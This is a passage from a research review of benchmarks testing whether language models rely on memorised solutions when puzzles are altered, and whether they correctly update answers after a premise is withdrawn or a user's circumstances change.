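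The three models that reproduced the fewest riddles did worst on the originals but better on the altered versions than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same pattern holds for individual riddles. When a model's continuation was closer to the real text by one standard deviation, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. A 50% chance of a correct answer would become 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version. This is a correlation, but the analysis allowed for some models being better overall and some riddles being easier.

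A model that has memorised a riddle can still solve an altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86.0% of the altered versions. Fascendini and colleagues report that they ran every model without extended reasoning (a long chain of thought written before the answer), so their results don't show whether more thinking would have helped the other models.

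### The same logic in a new setting

A model could also fail on an altered puzzle because the puzzle is too hard for it. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, checked this with 97 famous puzzles they had made trivial with very small edits. One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour.

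A group of 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can't all become maroon if two chameleons of different colors both change to the third color when they meet. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. The starting counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3. Every meeting lowers all three remainders by 1 (with 0 becoming 2), so they always differ. If all 45 chameleons were maroon, the counts would be 0, 0 and 45, and all three remainders would be 0. But with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle is easy. Each purple one meets a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon.

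Malek and colleagues then moved 64 of the altered puzzles to a new setting. For example, the chameleons in one puzzle became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever two rival fans meet, both switch to the third team. Every model did better on the new stories than on the altered originals, although the logic was the same. The models included several reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought. When models failed, they often reused steps from the original puzzle's harder solution.

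Rewording lowers accuracy, however, when the stored solution is the right one. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares well-known probability paradoxes with disguised versions that have the same structure. Accuracy was more than 20% lower on average for the disguised versions. The paper also includes an altered Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does best to switch to the remaining door. In the altered version, the contestant does best to stay, but several models still advised switching.

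### Rabbits that cannot breed

A long chain of thought gives a model more opportunity to notice a changed condition, but also to talk itself into ignoring it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ReasoningTrap, a set of 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini proposed five unusual conditions for each of 220 competition-level problems. Then o4-mini removed versions that were contradictory, unsolvable or too similar to the original, and a person checked the rest, leaving 84 of the 1,100 versions.

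One of the puzzles alters Fibonacci's problem about rabbits. In the original, a pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, as does each new pair, so the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is only ever one pair. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning of this condition but dismissed it as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and went back to Fibonacci's sequence. A model without extended reasoning correctly concluded that the population stays the same.

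The model changed the edited fact so that it fitted the old conclusion. Its response discussed the condition, so the edit wasn't ignored, but this isn't quite a local patch either, since that would have kept the edited fact.

Jang and colleagues sort such failures into three patterns. In "interpretation overload", the model keeps finding new readings of a plain condition, as with the rabbits. In "input distrust", it dismisses a condition as a typing or translation mistake. For example, one prompt stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and the model treated this statement as a typo. In "partial instruction attention", the model follows only some of the conditions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

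The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to distinguish responses that missed a condition from those that noticed it but set it aside. GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each response, and if these contained a step like one in the correct solution, the researchers counted the tested model as having noticed the condition. The table gives percentages for the puzzles, first without extended reasoning and then with it. In two rows, the second figure is for a separate reasoning model.

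| Model | Noticed the condition | Right, when it noticed | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 → 96.3 | 74.3 → 38.3 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2 → 97.4 | 74.2 → 38.5 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 → 79.7 | 80.0 → 65.9 | 73.3 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80.0 → 97.3 | 66.2 → 51.7 | 54.0 → 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 → 94.1 | 70.1 → 69.4 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 73.0 → 97.7 | 40.9 → 39.1 | 30.2 → 38.4 |

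With extended reasoning, the two Qwen3 models noticed the condition more often but solved far fewer puzzles. The middle column probably exaggerates the harm, because when a response is shorter than 15 paragraphs, GPT-4o-mini is given all of it, including the final answer, and is less likely to judge that a wrong response noticed the condition. In the last column, which avoids this problem, extended reasoning clearly hurt the Qwen3 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made little difference to DeepSeek and Gemini, and helped QwQ.

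Jang and colleagues also measured how far the reasoning drifted towards the original solution. They compared each paragraph with worked solutions to both versions of the problem, using a program that turns text into lists of numbers reflecting its meaning. Their contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original's solution. Accuracy hardly changed until this ratio reached about 40%, then fell steeply. Moderate ratios may have had little effect on accuracy because a paragraph that mentions the original solution in order to rule it out would probably count as contaminated too.

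The mathematics problems are weaker evidence, because some of the answer keys are wrong. Jang and colleagues print six of these problems as samples, and three are faulty. One asks for every x, other than 1, that satisfies

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

The answer key gives 3 and −1, but the left side is 0/0 when x is −1, so 3 is the only solution. In a second problem, the task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), using each number from 1 to 9 once, with six consecutive numbers in the numerator. The key gives 1/36, but (2·3·5 − 1·4·6)/(7·8·9) is 6/504, or 1/84. In the third, the task is to find the least value of a sum, but one term can be any number above 1, so there is no least value. A careful model would lose marks on such problems, which could make reasoning models look more rigid than they are.

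### From minus one back to twenty

Another way to alter a mathematics problem is to reverse it. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hides one number in a problem, gives the original answer, and asks for the hidden number. For example, a problem about the total cost of three £20 tickets could become one that gives the £20 price and the £60 total and asks how many tickets there were.

Sometimes a model gives the original answer to the reversed problem, an error that Zhao and colleagues call answer anchoring. In their example, the original answer is 20 and the right answer to the reversed problem is −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1. But it then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20, and it answered 20.

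The objection may have some merit. Zhao and colleagues print the model's reasoning without the problem, so a reader can't tell what the feet measure. An answer of −1 foot would make the item faulty if the question asks for a length, but it would be valid for a change in height or a position below a starting point. The second reading is more likely, because the method always takes the hidden number from the original problem, so −1 should have appeared there. The only checks were that Gemini 3 Flash could solve the reversed problem, got the hidden number, and found no sign of it in the text. These would not catch a question with a clear but physically absurd answer.

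Even a valid objection wouldn't lead to 20. The model's formula gives 99, since |−1| is 1, and a model can respond that a question has no sensible answer. The model seems to have written the calculation to reach 20. But 20 may have come from the prompt rather than from training, because the reversed problem states the original answer as a known fact.

Answer anchoring was also rare. Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models on reversed problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and the original answer appeared in 2.9% of responses. About a tenth of those responses, or roughly 3 in 1,000 overall, contained inconsistent arithmetic like that in the example. When a model had solved the original problem and then failed the reversed one, it gave the original answer only 1.5% of the time.

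The rate was lower on newer problems, at 0.4% for those from the 2025 AIME competition and 0.2% for AgentCoMa, a benchmark from 2026. These problems are less likely to have been in the models' training data, so the trend gives some support to memorisation, whereas copying from the prompt should be possible with both old and new problems. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the kind of answer required, and Zhao and colleagues call their evidence for memorisation suggestive rather than conclusive.

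### Missed, mistrusted or overruled

When a model gives the original answer to an altered puzzle, it may have failed to detect the change, treated it as a typing error, or detected it and still followed a memorised solution. It may also be unable to solve the altered puzzle. The final answer looks much the same in each case, but changing the prompt should affect it differently depending on the cause.

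| Explanation | The model restates the conditions first | The prompt says that the wording is deliberate | The same logic appears in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It missed the change | Gives the original condition | May improve, if the model reads more closely | Improves |
| It took the change for a typing error | Gives the new condition and doubts it | Improves | Improves |
| It followed a memorised solution | Gives the new condition | Little change | Improves |
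| It can't solve the altered puzzle | Gives the new condition | No change | No change |

The results of Malek and colleagues count against the last explanation, since every model improved in the new setting. They don't distinguish between the other three. A story about football fans has no famous version, so the model can't recall one, take a number for a mistake because it differs from one, or skim because it recognizes one.

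Few of the reasoning models' failures on puzzles seem to come from missing the change. Qwen3-32B began a correct step 96.3% of the time and still got most answers wrong. This evidence comes from the written reasoning, which may not show everything that determines the answer. The one-sentence explanations in the riddle experiment are even weaker evidence of whether a model noticed the change.

Jang and colleagues tested the second explanation by telling Qwen3-32B, in three different wordings, that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. In attempts where the model had noticed the changed condition, accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 33.3% to between 38.2% and 45.3%, depending on the wording. The model scored 75.4% on the original problems. Suspicion of typing errors may therefore account for some of the failures, but the smallest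 gain is within the margin of error, and the faulty answer keys limit how far the score could have risen.

Treating the change as a typing error is sometimes reasonable. People misquote riddles, and someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Friday and leave three days later on Monday has probably misremembered the question. The most helpful reply would answer the question as written and mention the famous version. In the riddle experiment, however, the prompt required a single answer, and the scoring excluded ambiguous responses, including those that gave several answers.

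### When the old answer does not come back

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memorised solutions fully explain why models do worse on altered material. The study took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, and asked questions that required the same reasoning. All nine models did worse on the invented versions when the answer depended on the replaced details, by up to 15.7% on one type of question. But their wrong answers were rarely the ones that had been correct for the real passage, as they often would be if the models were only repeating memorised solutions. Familiar material evidently helps a model reason in some way other than by supplying the answer.

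*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that several solutions became valid, including the original, and found no sign that models favoured the original. For the three models that allowed a comparison, the original solution came up at most 1.3 percentage points more often than the models' usual search habits would predict, well within the margin of error. The models may never have seen these puzzles in training, and choosing the original solution would not have been a mistake. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model has memorised a puzzle just because it is public.

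A model may also apply a general pattern. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes how three leading models answered altered problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from example sentences. Some answers contradicted the altered examples. The models could have memorised the published answers, but they could also have applied patterns from widely used languages.

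This habit matters more in medicine than in riddles. *MedEinst* (2026) presents diagnostic cases that contain subtle evidence against the diagnosis the rest of the case suggests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models on ordinary cases, but they were also highly prone to keep the familiar diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this error at a rate of 60.9%, well above some less capable models. A memorised text is an unlikely cause. The model has learned which symptoms usually go with which disease, and these associations are correct for most patients.

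The newest models in the riddle experiment, such as GPT-5.4, date from early 2026, and models from late 2026 may handle altered puzzles better. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests later models, but on unaltered, human-written puzzles. On 255 of these, with hints, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes, at 84–86%. These scores are little evidence of how well the models would solve altered versions, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of the original riddles than any other model in the experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, and fewer of the altered ones.

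## Withdrawing a premise during a conversation

The altered riddles contained the change from the start, but in a conversation a change often comes after the model has answered, and the original premise and the model's answer both stay in the prompt. Suppose someone asks a model to choose one of three candidates by taking whoever has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody does. A scored 7, B scored 9, C scored 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The person then withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice because B has the highest score, but many models switch to A.

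*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) used this task to measure over-retraction. A model makes this mistake when it tells the concert visitor to leave the coat at home because Saturday's forecast no longer applies.

### What should follow from a withdrawal

Park and colleagues write E₀ for the evidence at the start, including the facts and the rules, and R for the items that the user withdraws. The remaining evidence is

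E₁ = E₀ ∖ R

that is, E₀ without R. The right answers before and after the withdrawal come from applying the same procedure to each set:

y₀ = f(Cl(E₀), q) and y₁ = f(Cl(E₁), q)

Cl(E) is everything that follows from the evidence E, and f picks out the answer to the question q. With the full evidence, B has priority, so y₀ is B. Without the priority statement, the rule uses the scores instead, and y₁ is still B, so the case is answer-preserving. If A had scored 9 and B 7, y₁ would be A and the case would be answer-changing.

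This is contraction rather than revision, so a conclusion that loses its only support becomes unknown, not false.

The formula deletes R and computes the answer again without using the earlier one. A model can't delete anything from the conversation, so it has to work out which earlier text the withdrawal refers to, stop using that text, and keep using the rest.

Besides the selection task, Park and colleagues adapted three existing sets of reasoning problems:

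| Task | Evidence and question | Withdrawal that preserves the answer | Withdrawal that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (tracking where people are) | Mary moved to the kitchen, then to the garden. Where is she? | The kitchen report: still the garden | The garden report: now the kitchen |
| FOLIO (logic) | Every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat, and Anna is a teacher. Is Milo an animal? | "Anna is a teacher": still true | "Milo is a cat": now unknown |
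| ProofWriter (logic) | Anne is blue and kind. Blue people are quiet, and so are kind people. Is Anne quiet? | "Anne is blue": still true | Both facts about Anne: now unknown |

The ProofWriter cases also withdraw some unrelated facts so that every case removes three items. In the selection task and the question about Anne, the withdrawal removes one reason for the answer but leaves another. In the questions about Mary and Milo, the statement withdrawn in the preserving case was never a reason for the answer, so the model only has to keep its answer.

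### Reacting without recomputing

Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 4 to 32 billion weights. Each model answered the original question, received the withdrawal, and answered again, either directly or after writing a brief reason. These are the average percentages of right answers:

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Preserving, direct | Changing, direct | Preserving, with a reason | Changing, with a reason |
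|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

A model can get every changing case in the selection task right without recomputing anything, by striking B off the list and taking the better of the other two candidates. The models' score of 93.1% on these cases therefore doesn't by itself show that they update correctly. The shortcut scores 100% on changing cases, where B is never the highest scorer, and 0% on preserving cases, where B always is. OLMo-3-7B scored 98.9% and 0.2%, almost exactly this pattern, and Qwen3-14B scored 100% and 17.1%.

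Hardly any of the ten models scored near the average of 46.7%. In preserving cases, three of them scored below 6%, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.1% and Qwen3-32B scored 97.8%. Size explains only part of this variation, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

Other tests allow a similar shortcut. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) makes small edits to the premises of logic problems and records whether a model keeps an outdated answer, changes a correct one or declines to commit. It found that small models of similar size fail in different ways. However, as Park and colleagues point out, removing support in *DeltaLogic* always makes the right answer "unknown". A model that replied "unknown" to every removal would get all those items right.

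The same reply works for the changing cases in FOLIO, which probably explains why accuracy on them rose from 63.1% before the withdrawal to 81.3% after it. The low scores on the two logic tasks are harder to interpret than those on the selection task. The models often got the original question wrong, so not every later error is an over-retraction. Park and colleagues also produced all 500 of their FOLIO test cases from 24 original problems, by renaming things, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

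On bAbI the pattern reversed, and direct answers were worse when the answer should have changed. When the report about the garden is withdrawn, the model has to return to an earlier report that the garden report had superseded. The correct answer is then the kitchen, so "unknown" and any other new location are wrong. Qwen3-14B scored 88.8% on the preserving cases and 56.2% on the changing ones, the opposite of its pattern on the selection task. So the models don't simply give up their answers whenever something is withdrawn. They seem to do well when an easy reaction happens to be right.

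### What the written reasons show

Writing a brief reason first raised accuracy in the preserving selection cases from 46.7% to 74.5%. Qwen3-14B improved from 17.1% to 97.5%, but Mistral 7B improved only from 5.4% to 9.0%. Gemma 3 4B improved from 61.7% to 97.5%, but its score on changing cases fell from 55.8% to 43.2%, so it had become more inclined to stay with B whether or not B had the highest score.

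In one case, candidate S had priority and scored 837, while X scored 774 and U scored 701. After the withdrawal, Gemma 3 27B wrote that S no longer had priority, so the highest score should decide, and that X had the highest score at 774. It stated the rule correctly but left S out of the comparison. With the scores of S and X swapped, nearly the same reasoning led it to the right answer. Park and colleagues picked this example because many models failed on it, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

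One ProofWriter problem produced two different mistakes. Its facts were that the bald eagle is big and that it is blue, and it had a rule that if the bald eagle is big, it is blue. If the fact that the eagle is blue is withdrawn, the eagle is still blue, because this follows from the rule and the fact that it is big. All five models that Park and colleagues quote got this wrong when they gave a reason. Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote that no remaining rule or fact stated that the eagle was blue.

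When the rule was also withdrawn, the correct answer became "unknown". Qwen3-32B correctly wrote that the statement could no longer be derived, but then answered "false", treating a lack of support for the statement as evidence against it.

### Hiding the evidence or the earlier answer

Park and colleagues tested whether the model's own earlier reply causes the trouble. In nine of the models, they blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to the original evidence, the earlier answer, or both at every layer.

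With nothing hidden, these nine models got 51.3% of the preserving selection cases right. Hiding the earlier answer raised this by 0.9 percentage points, and hiding the evidence lowered it by 12.3. The earlier answer did little harm on average, but its effect varied by model. Hiding it raised Qwen3-4B's score by 22.2 points and lowered Gemma 3 4B's by 17.9.

On the preserving bAbI cases, hiding either the reports or the model's own reply lowered the score by less than 10 points, while hiding both lowered it by 39.3. This would make sense if the model could get Mary's location from either one alone. On FOLIO, the blocking made almost no difference to the averages.

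Park and colleagues warn against reading these figures as causal effects. The unblocked scores came from a separate run, with different software and separately generated first answers. The blocking was also incomplete. For example, information from the evidence could still reach the last token through the words of the withdrawal message. The model may therefore have used the evidence even where blocking lowered the score only slightly.

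They also asked the models whether they needed to look at the original evidence again. Before any withdrawal, the models answered yes at most 4% of the time. After one, they answered yes more often, but less often in preserving cases than in changing ones on every task except selection. The lower rate is reasonable when the withdrawn statement was irrelevant. But when it was one of two reasons for the answer, the model has to check the other reason to establish that the answer still holds. These reports may have little to do with how a model reaches its answer.

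### Instructions and training

If models can recompute but fail to do so unprompted, a reminder should help. Park and colleagues added a reminder after the withdrawal for five of the models. One version told the model to answer from the remaining evidence and to "keep the previous answer if it is still supported". Instructions of this kind raised direct accuracy in preserving cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points, from 41.9% to about 45%.

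On the selection task, reminders about the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and general advice to read carefully and answer accurately raised it by 7.0 points, so most of the benefit had little to do with the content of the reminders. Both kinds of instruction slightly lowered the score on FOLIO. In one FOLIO problem, the reminder led Gemma 3 4B to answer "unknown" whether or not the deciding premise was still there, which corrected one answer and made the other wrong.

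Finetuning raised accuracy much more. Park and colleagues trained the same five models on the correct answers to 500 withdrawal cases per task, or 1,000 for selection. Accuracy on new preserving cases from the same task rose by between 31.5 points (bAbI) and 53.2 points (ProofWriter). Qwen3-14B's accuracy on selection rose from 17.1% to 99.8%.

Little of this carried over. Models trained only on the selection task improved in preserving cases by 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter, but Llama-3.1-8B got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO. The selection task may allow a shortcut, because the right answer after every withdrawal, in both kinds of case, is the candidate with the highest score. A model can learn to choose by score whenever it sees a withdrawal, without learning to check what the withdrawn statement had supported. Park and colleagues leave open whether their training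 taught reassessment or only shortcuts like this.

### When a model should change its answer and doesn't

Earlier tests mostly added information to a conversation instead of withdrawing it. For the Belief-R dataset, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) adapted an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne ran on people in 1989. A model reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads a third premise, that if the library stays open, she will study late there. Most people now withdraw the conclusion, because the library might be closed. If the third premise is instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, the conclusion still holds.

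Belief-R paired cases that require a model to change its conclusion with cases that don't, two years before Park and colleagues did so for withdrawals. About 30 models generally struggled with these cases, and those that were better at changing their conclusions were often worse at keeping them. A model that simply leans towards one response would show the same trade-off.

Its answer key is open to objection, though. The question is what "necessarily" follows, and in strict logic the first two premises are enough to conclude that the woman studies late, whatever the third adds. The key is based on how most human annotators understood the premises, and a model that kept its conclusion may have been reasoning more literally than they did. When a premise is withdrawn, the right answer doesn't depend on this kind of interpretation.

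Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, avoid the problem by telling the model that general rules have exceptions and computing the right answer after each new fact. Their program generates conversations about invented things, so that a model can't rely on parametric knowledge. There are two kinds of reasoning:

- In default reasoning, a general rule holds until an exception appears. If tools are generally made of titanium and a Zibber is a tool, the Zibber is presumably titanium, until a message says that it is an exception. Some conversations also include two experts who disagree, one of them more reliable.
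- In inheritance reasoning, a property passes down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks it on the way to the thing in question. A block on a neighbouring branch should make no difference.

Sadhu and colleagues measured how often a model got stuck on its first answer, using parts of conversations in which the right answer at the end differed from the right answer at the start. The anchoring rate is the share of these parts in which the model ended with its first answer and that answer was wrong.

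| Model | Default reasoning | Inheritance reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.483 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.433 | 0.051 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.396 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.189 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.119 | 0.338 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.020 | 0.003 |

GPT-5.1 kept an outdated first answer in 43% of cases in default reasoning and 5% in inheritance reasoning. Gemma 4 E4B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse on inheritance. Sadhu and colleagues think default reasoning is generally harder because its updates are more varied. The default conversations are also much longer, which may explain some of the difference. The hard default conversations contain about 62 questions each, compared with about 17 to 20 in the hard inheritance ones.

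A model can have a low anchoring rate and still update badly. GPT-5-mini almost never finished on an outdated first answer, but when it had just answered "yes" in default reasoning and the next message undermined that answer, its new answer was right only 20.3% of the time. The anchoring rate compares only the first and last answers, and it doesn't count cases where a model moves from one wrong answer to another.

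GPT-5.1 was right 97.0% of the time when new evidence supported its "yes", and 3.5% of the time when new evidence undermined it. Sadhu and colleagues call this gap confirmation bias, by analogy with people who accept evidence for what they already believe and resist evidence against it. But a model that repeated "yes" regardless of the evidence would produce almost the same figures, so GPT-5.1 may only have been repeating its earlier answer.

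The prompts told every model to output a single word with no explanation, which makes the effect of extended reasoning especially informative. In default reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 97.6% on supporting evidence and 30.7% on undermining evidence without extended reasoning, and 88.1% and 87.3% with it. The only other reasoning model tested, GPT-5-mini, still had a large gap, so extended reasoning may not always help this much.

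After each update in default reasoning, Sadhu and colleagues also asked models whether it had strengthened or weakened the case for the conclusion. When an update undermined its "yes", GPT-5-mini recognised this 95.4% of the time but gave the right answer only 20.3% of the time, which looks like a local patch.

The order of the questions complicates that interpretation. The model had always answered the question about the conclusion first. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models, Gemma 4 31B's recognition of undermining updates fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. Answering the conclusion question first had evidently helped these models recognize the update, so they may not have understood it when they gave their conclusion. GPT-5-mini was not among the six. The reluctance to change a "yes" persisted after the reversal and became stronger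 for Qwen3-32B.

Some models in *DERELAB* also made the opposite mistake. In the easier branching hierarchies, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36.2% of the updates that should have had no effect. GPT-5.1 did so after 0.9%.

Both studies tested Qwen3-32B answering directly. It was almost perfect on the selection task, whether or not the answer should have changed, but had the highest anchoring rate of any model in default reasoning. The tests differ in how clearly they signal a change, which might explain the contrast. Park and colleagues tell the model to withdraw a particular statement and then repeat the question. That may suggest that a new answer is due, which would encourage over-retraction in weaker models. In *DERELAB*, the exception is one more fact in a long series, most of which may not change the answer. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has varied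 the signal while keeping the problem the same.

People also tend to keep relying on information after it has been withdrawn. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave participants a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still referred to the paint or gas when explaining the fire. They did so less when the reports also gave another cause, such as arson. *The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction* (2022), a review by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, describes the effect as well established. Corrections usually reduce people's reliance on the original claim but don't eliminate it, and they work better when they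 supply an alternative explanation.

The comparison with models is limited because people have to remember the reports, whereas a model has the whole conversation in its prompt. The over-retraction on the selection task is also the opposite of what Johnson and Seifert found, since those models withdrew a conclusion that they could still have supported.

### How accurately a model reads the conversation

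To update correctly, a model also needs an accurate record of what the speakers said. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, in *PRAGWORLD* (2026), tested this by making small changes to short conversations and asking yes-or-no questions about them. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the reply changes from "he didn't" to "he did". Other changes swap two objects, turn "all" into "some", or turn "and" into "or". Only some of the changes reverse the right answer.

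The model reads each version from the beginning, so it has no earlier answer to keep or revise. In the hand-written set, GPT-3.5 was right 71.9% of the time when the change should have reversed the answer and 69.2% of the time when it should not have. The other larger models were also about equally accurate in both cases.

Models that answered one version of a conversation correctly could still get others wrong. Vashistha and colleagues counted a conversation as solved only if the model answered correctly for the original and every altered version. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 72.1% of the altered versions but solved only 49.0% of the conversations, tied for the best result among the ten models before finetuning. All ten were small or old by 2026, and several strongly favoured one answer. GPT-3.5, for example, got 93.7% of the questions right when the correct answer was "no" and 52.7% when it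 was "yes".

Vashistha and colleagues also asked simple questions about who and what the conversation had mentioned, at several points in 15 of the conversations. The models did better on these, and Llama 3.1 8B got 85.2% right. Much of the information was therefore available to the model, and some of its other errors probably came from what it inferred. For example, when a speaker asks about oranges and hears "I left the watermelons there", the listener has to infer that there are no oranges.

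To find the layers responsible, Vashistha and colleagues also switched off the feed-forward module in one layer at a time and measured accuracy again. In Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, accuracy fell when they switched it off in layers 2, 9 or 16. It rose for seven other layers, which they call harmful and suspect of encoding misleading shortcuts. The harmful layers lowered accuracy most on questions about conversations in which "and" had become "or", and least on those in which two objects had changed places.

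That evidence is suggestive at best. Phi-3.5-mini answered "no" too often, so switching off a module could have raised its score by making "yes" more likely, without improving how well it tracked the conversation. Finetuning on 2,114 automatically altered conversations raised the share of conversations Phi-3.5-mini solved from 49.0% to only 52.0%, though Llama 3.1 8B improved from 49.0% to 59.2%.

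## Life changes that make an assistant's memories out of date

A user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks it to recommend some gear. Months later, the same user mentions breaking a leg at basketball and asks how to recover. If they then ask for help with this week's commute, the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling, even though the second message doesn't contradict the first.

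Here the model has to infer, without being told, that a new fact affects an old one, which may be dozens of conversations back, whereas someone who explicitly withdraws a premise at least identifies the statement to drop. The cycling example comes from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 400 such cases. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

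### Conflicts that nobody states

Chao and colleagues call the cyclist's situation an implicit conflict, which they define by two conditions. First, an earlier message supports a belief about the user, and a later message makes that belief false:

mₙ ⊨ₖ ¬vₒ(a)

Here mₙ is the new message, k is general knowledge, and vₒ(a) is the old value of some attribute a, such as how the user gets to work. The symbol ⊨ means entailment, so the new message, combined with general knowledge, rules out the old belief. Second, no message after the original one explicitly denies or corrects the belief.

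In half of the scenarios (Type I), both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half (Type II), the new message changes one attribute, and that change affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The broken leg is the edited fact, and whether the user still cycles is a dependent conclusion, although the user never says that one depends on the other.

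To build the scenarios, Chao and colleagues listed 104 everyday attributes, such as bedtime, debt and pets. One language model invented a person and a statement about one attribute, and another wrote the later message. An automatic check then tested whether both messages were plausible, whether they conflicted, and whether the conflict was implicit. At least one team member reviewed each scenario.

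Language models turned the two messages into short conversations, which the researchers placed among 48 unrelated ones to make a history of about 150,000 tokens. The researchers removed any filler conversations that might affect the attribute in question. They also checked the date of the final questions, because a broken leg heals and the user may eventually cycle again.

### Three questions about one commute

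Each scenario comes with three questions, which the model answers separately:

- State resolution asks directly whether the old belief still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- Premise resistance takes the old belief for granted, for example by requesting a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- Implicit policy adaptation asks for help that depends on the new state but mentions neither message, for example a commute plan for this week.

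The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Type I before the slash and Type II after it. The last three systems are memory frameworks, which store notes from past conversations and retrieve some of them for each question. All three use GPT-4o-mini to write their answers. CUPMEM is a prototype by Chao and colleagues.

| System | Direct question | Question that presupposes the old belief | Request for help | Overall |
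|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

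In Type I scenarios, the direct question is close to asking for the edited fact itself. A model that answers it correctly and then plans around the old state has made a local patch. Qwen3.5-27B passed the direct question in 76% of these scenarios and the request for help in 39%, so it made a local patch in at least 37% of them. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the language model that graded the answers was strict about requests for help. In a check, it rejected 7 of the 42 answers to these requests that human graders had accepted.

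In Type II scenarios, even the direct question tests a consequence of the change. If a model has information about the user's broken leg but answers that the user still cycles, it has missed the first inference before being asked for a plan.

However, the direct question also indicates which belief to check, while the model has to infer this from the request for help. Some of the gap may therefore come from models that could have drawn the right conclusion but did not check the relevant belief.

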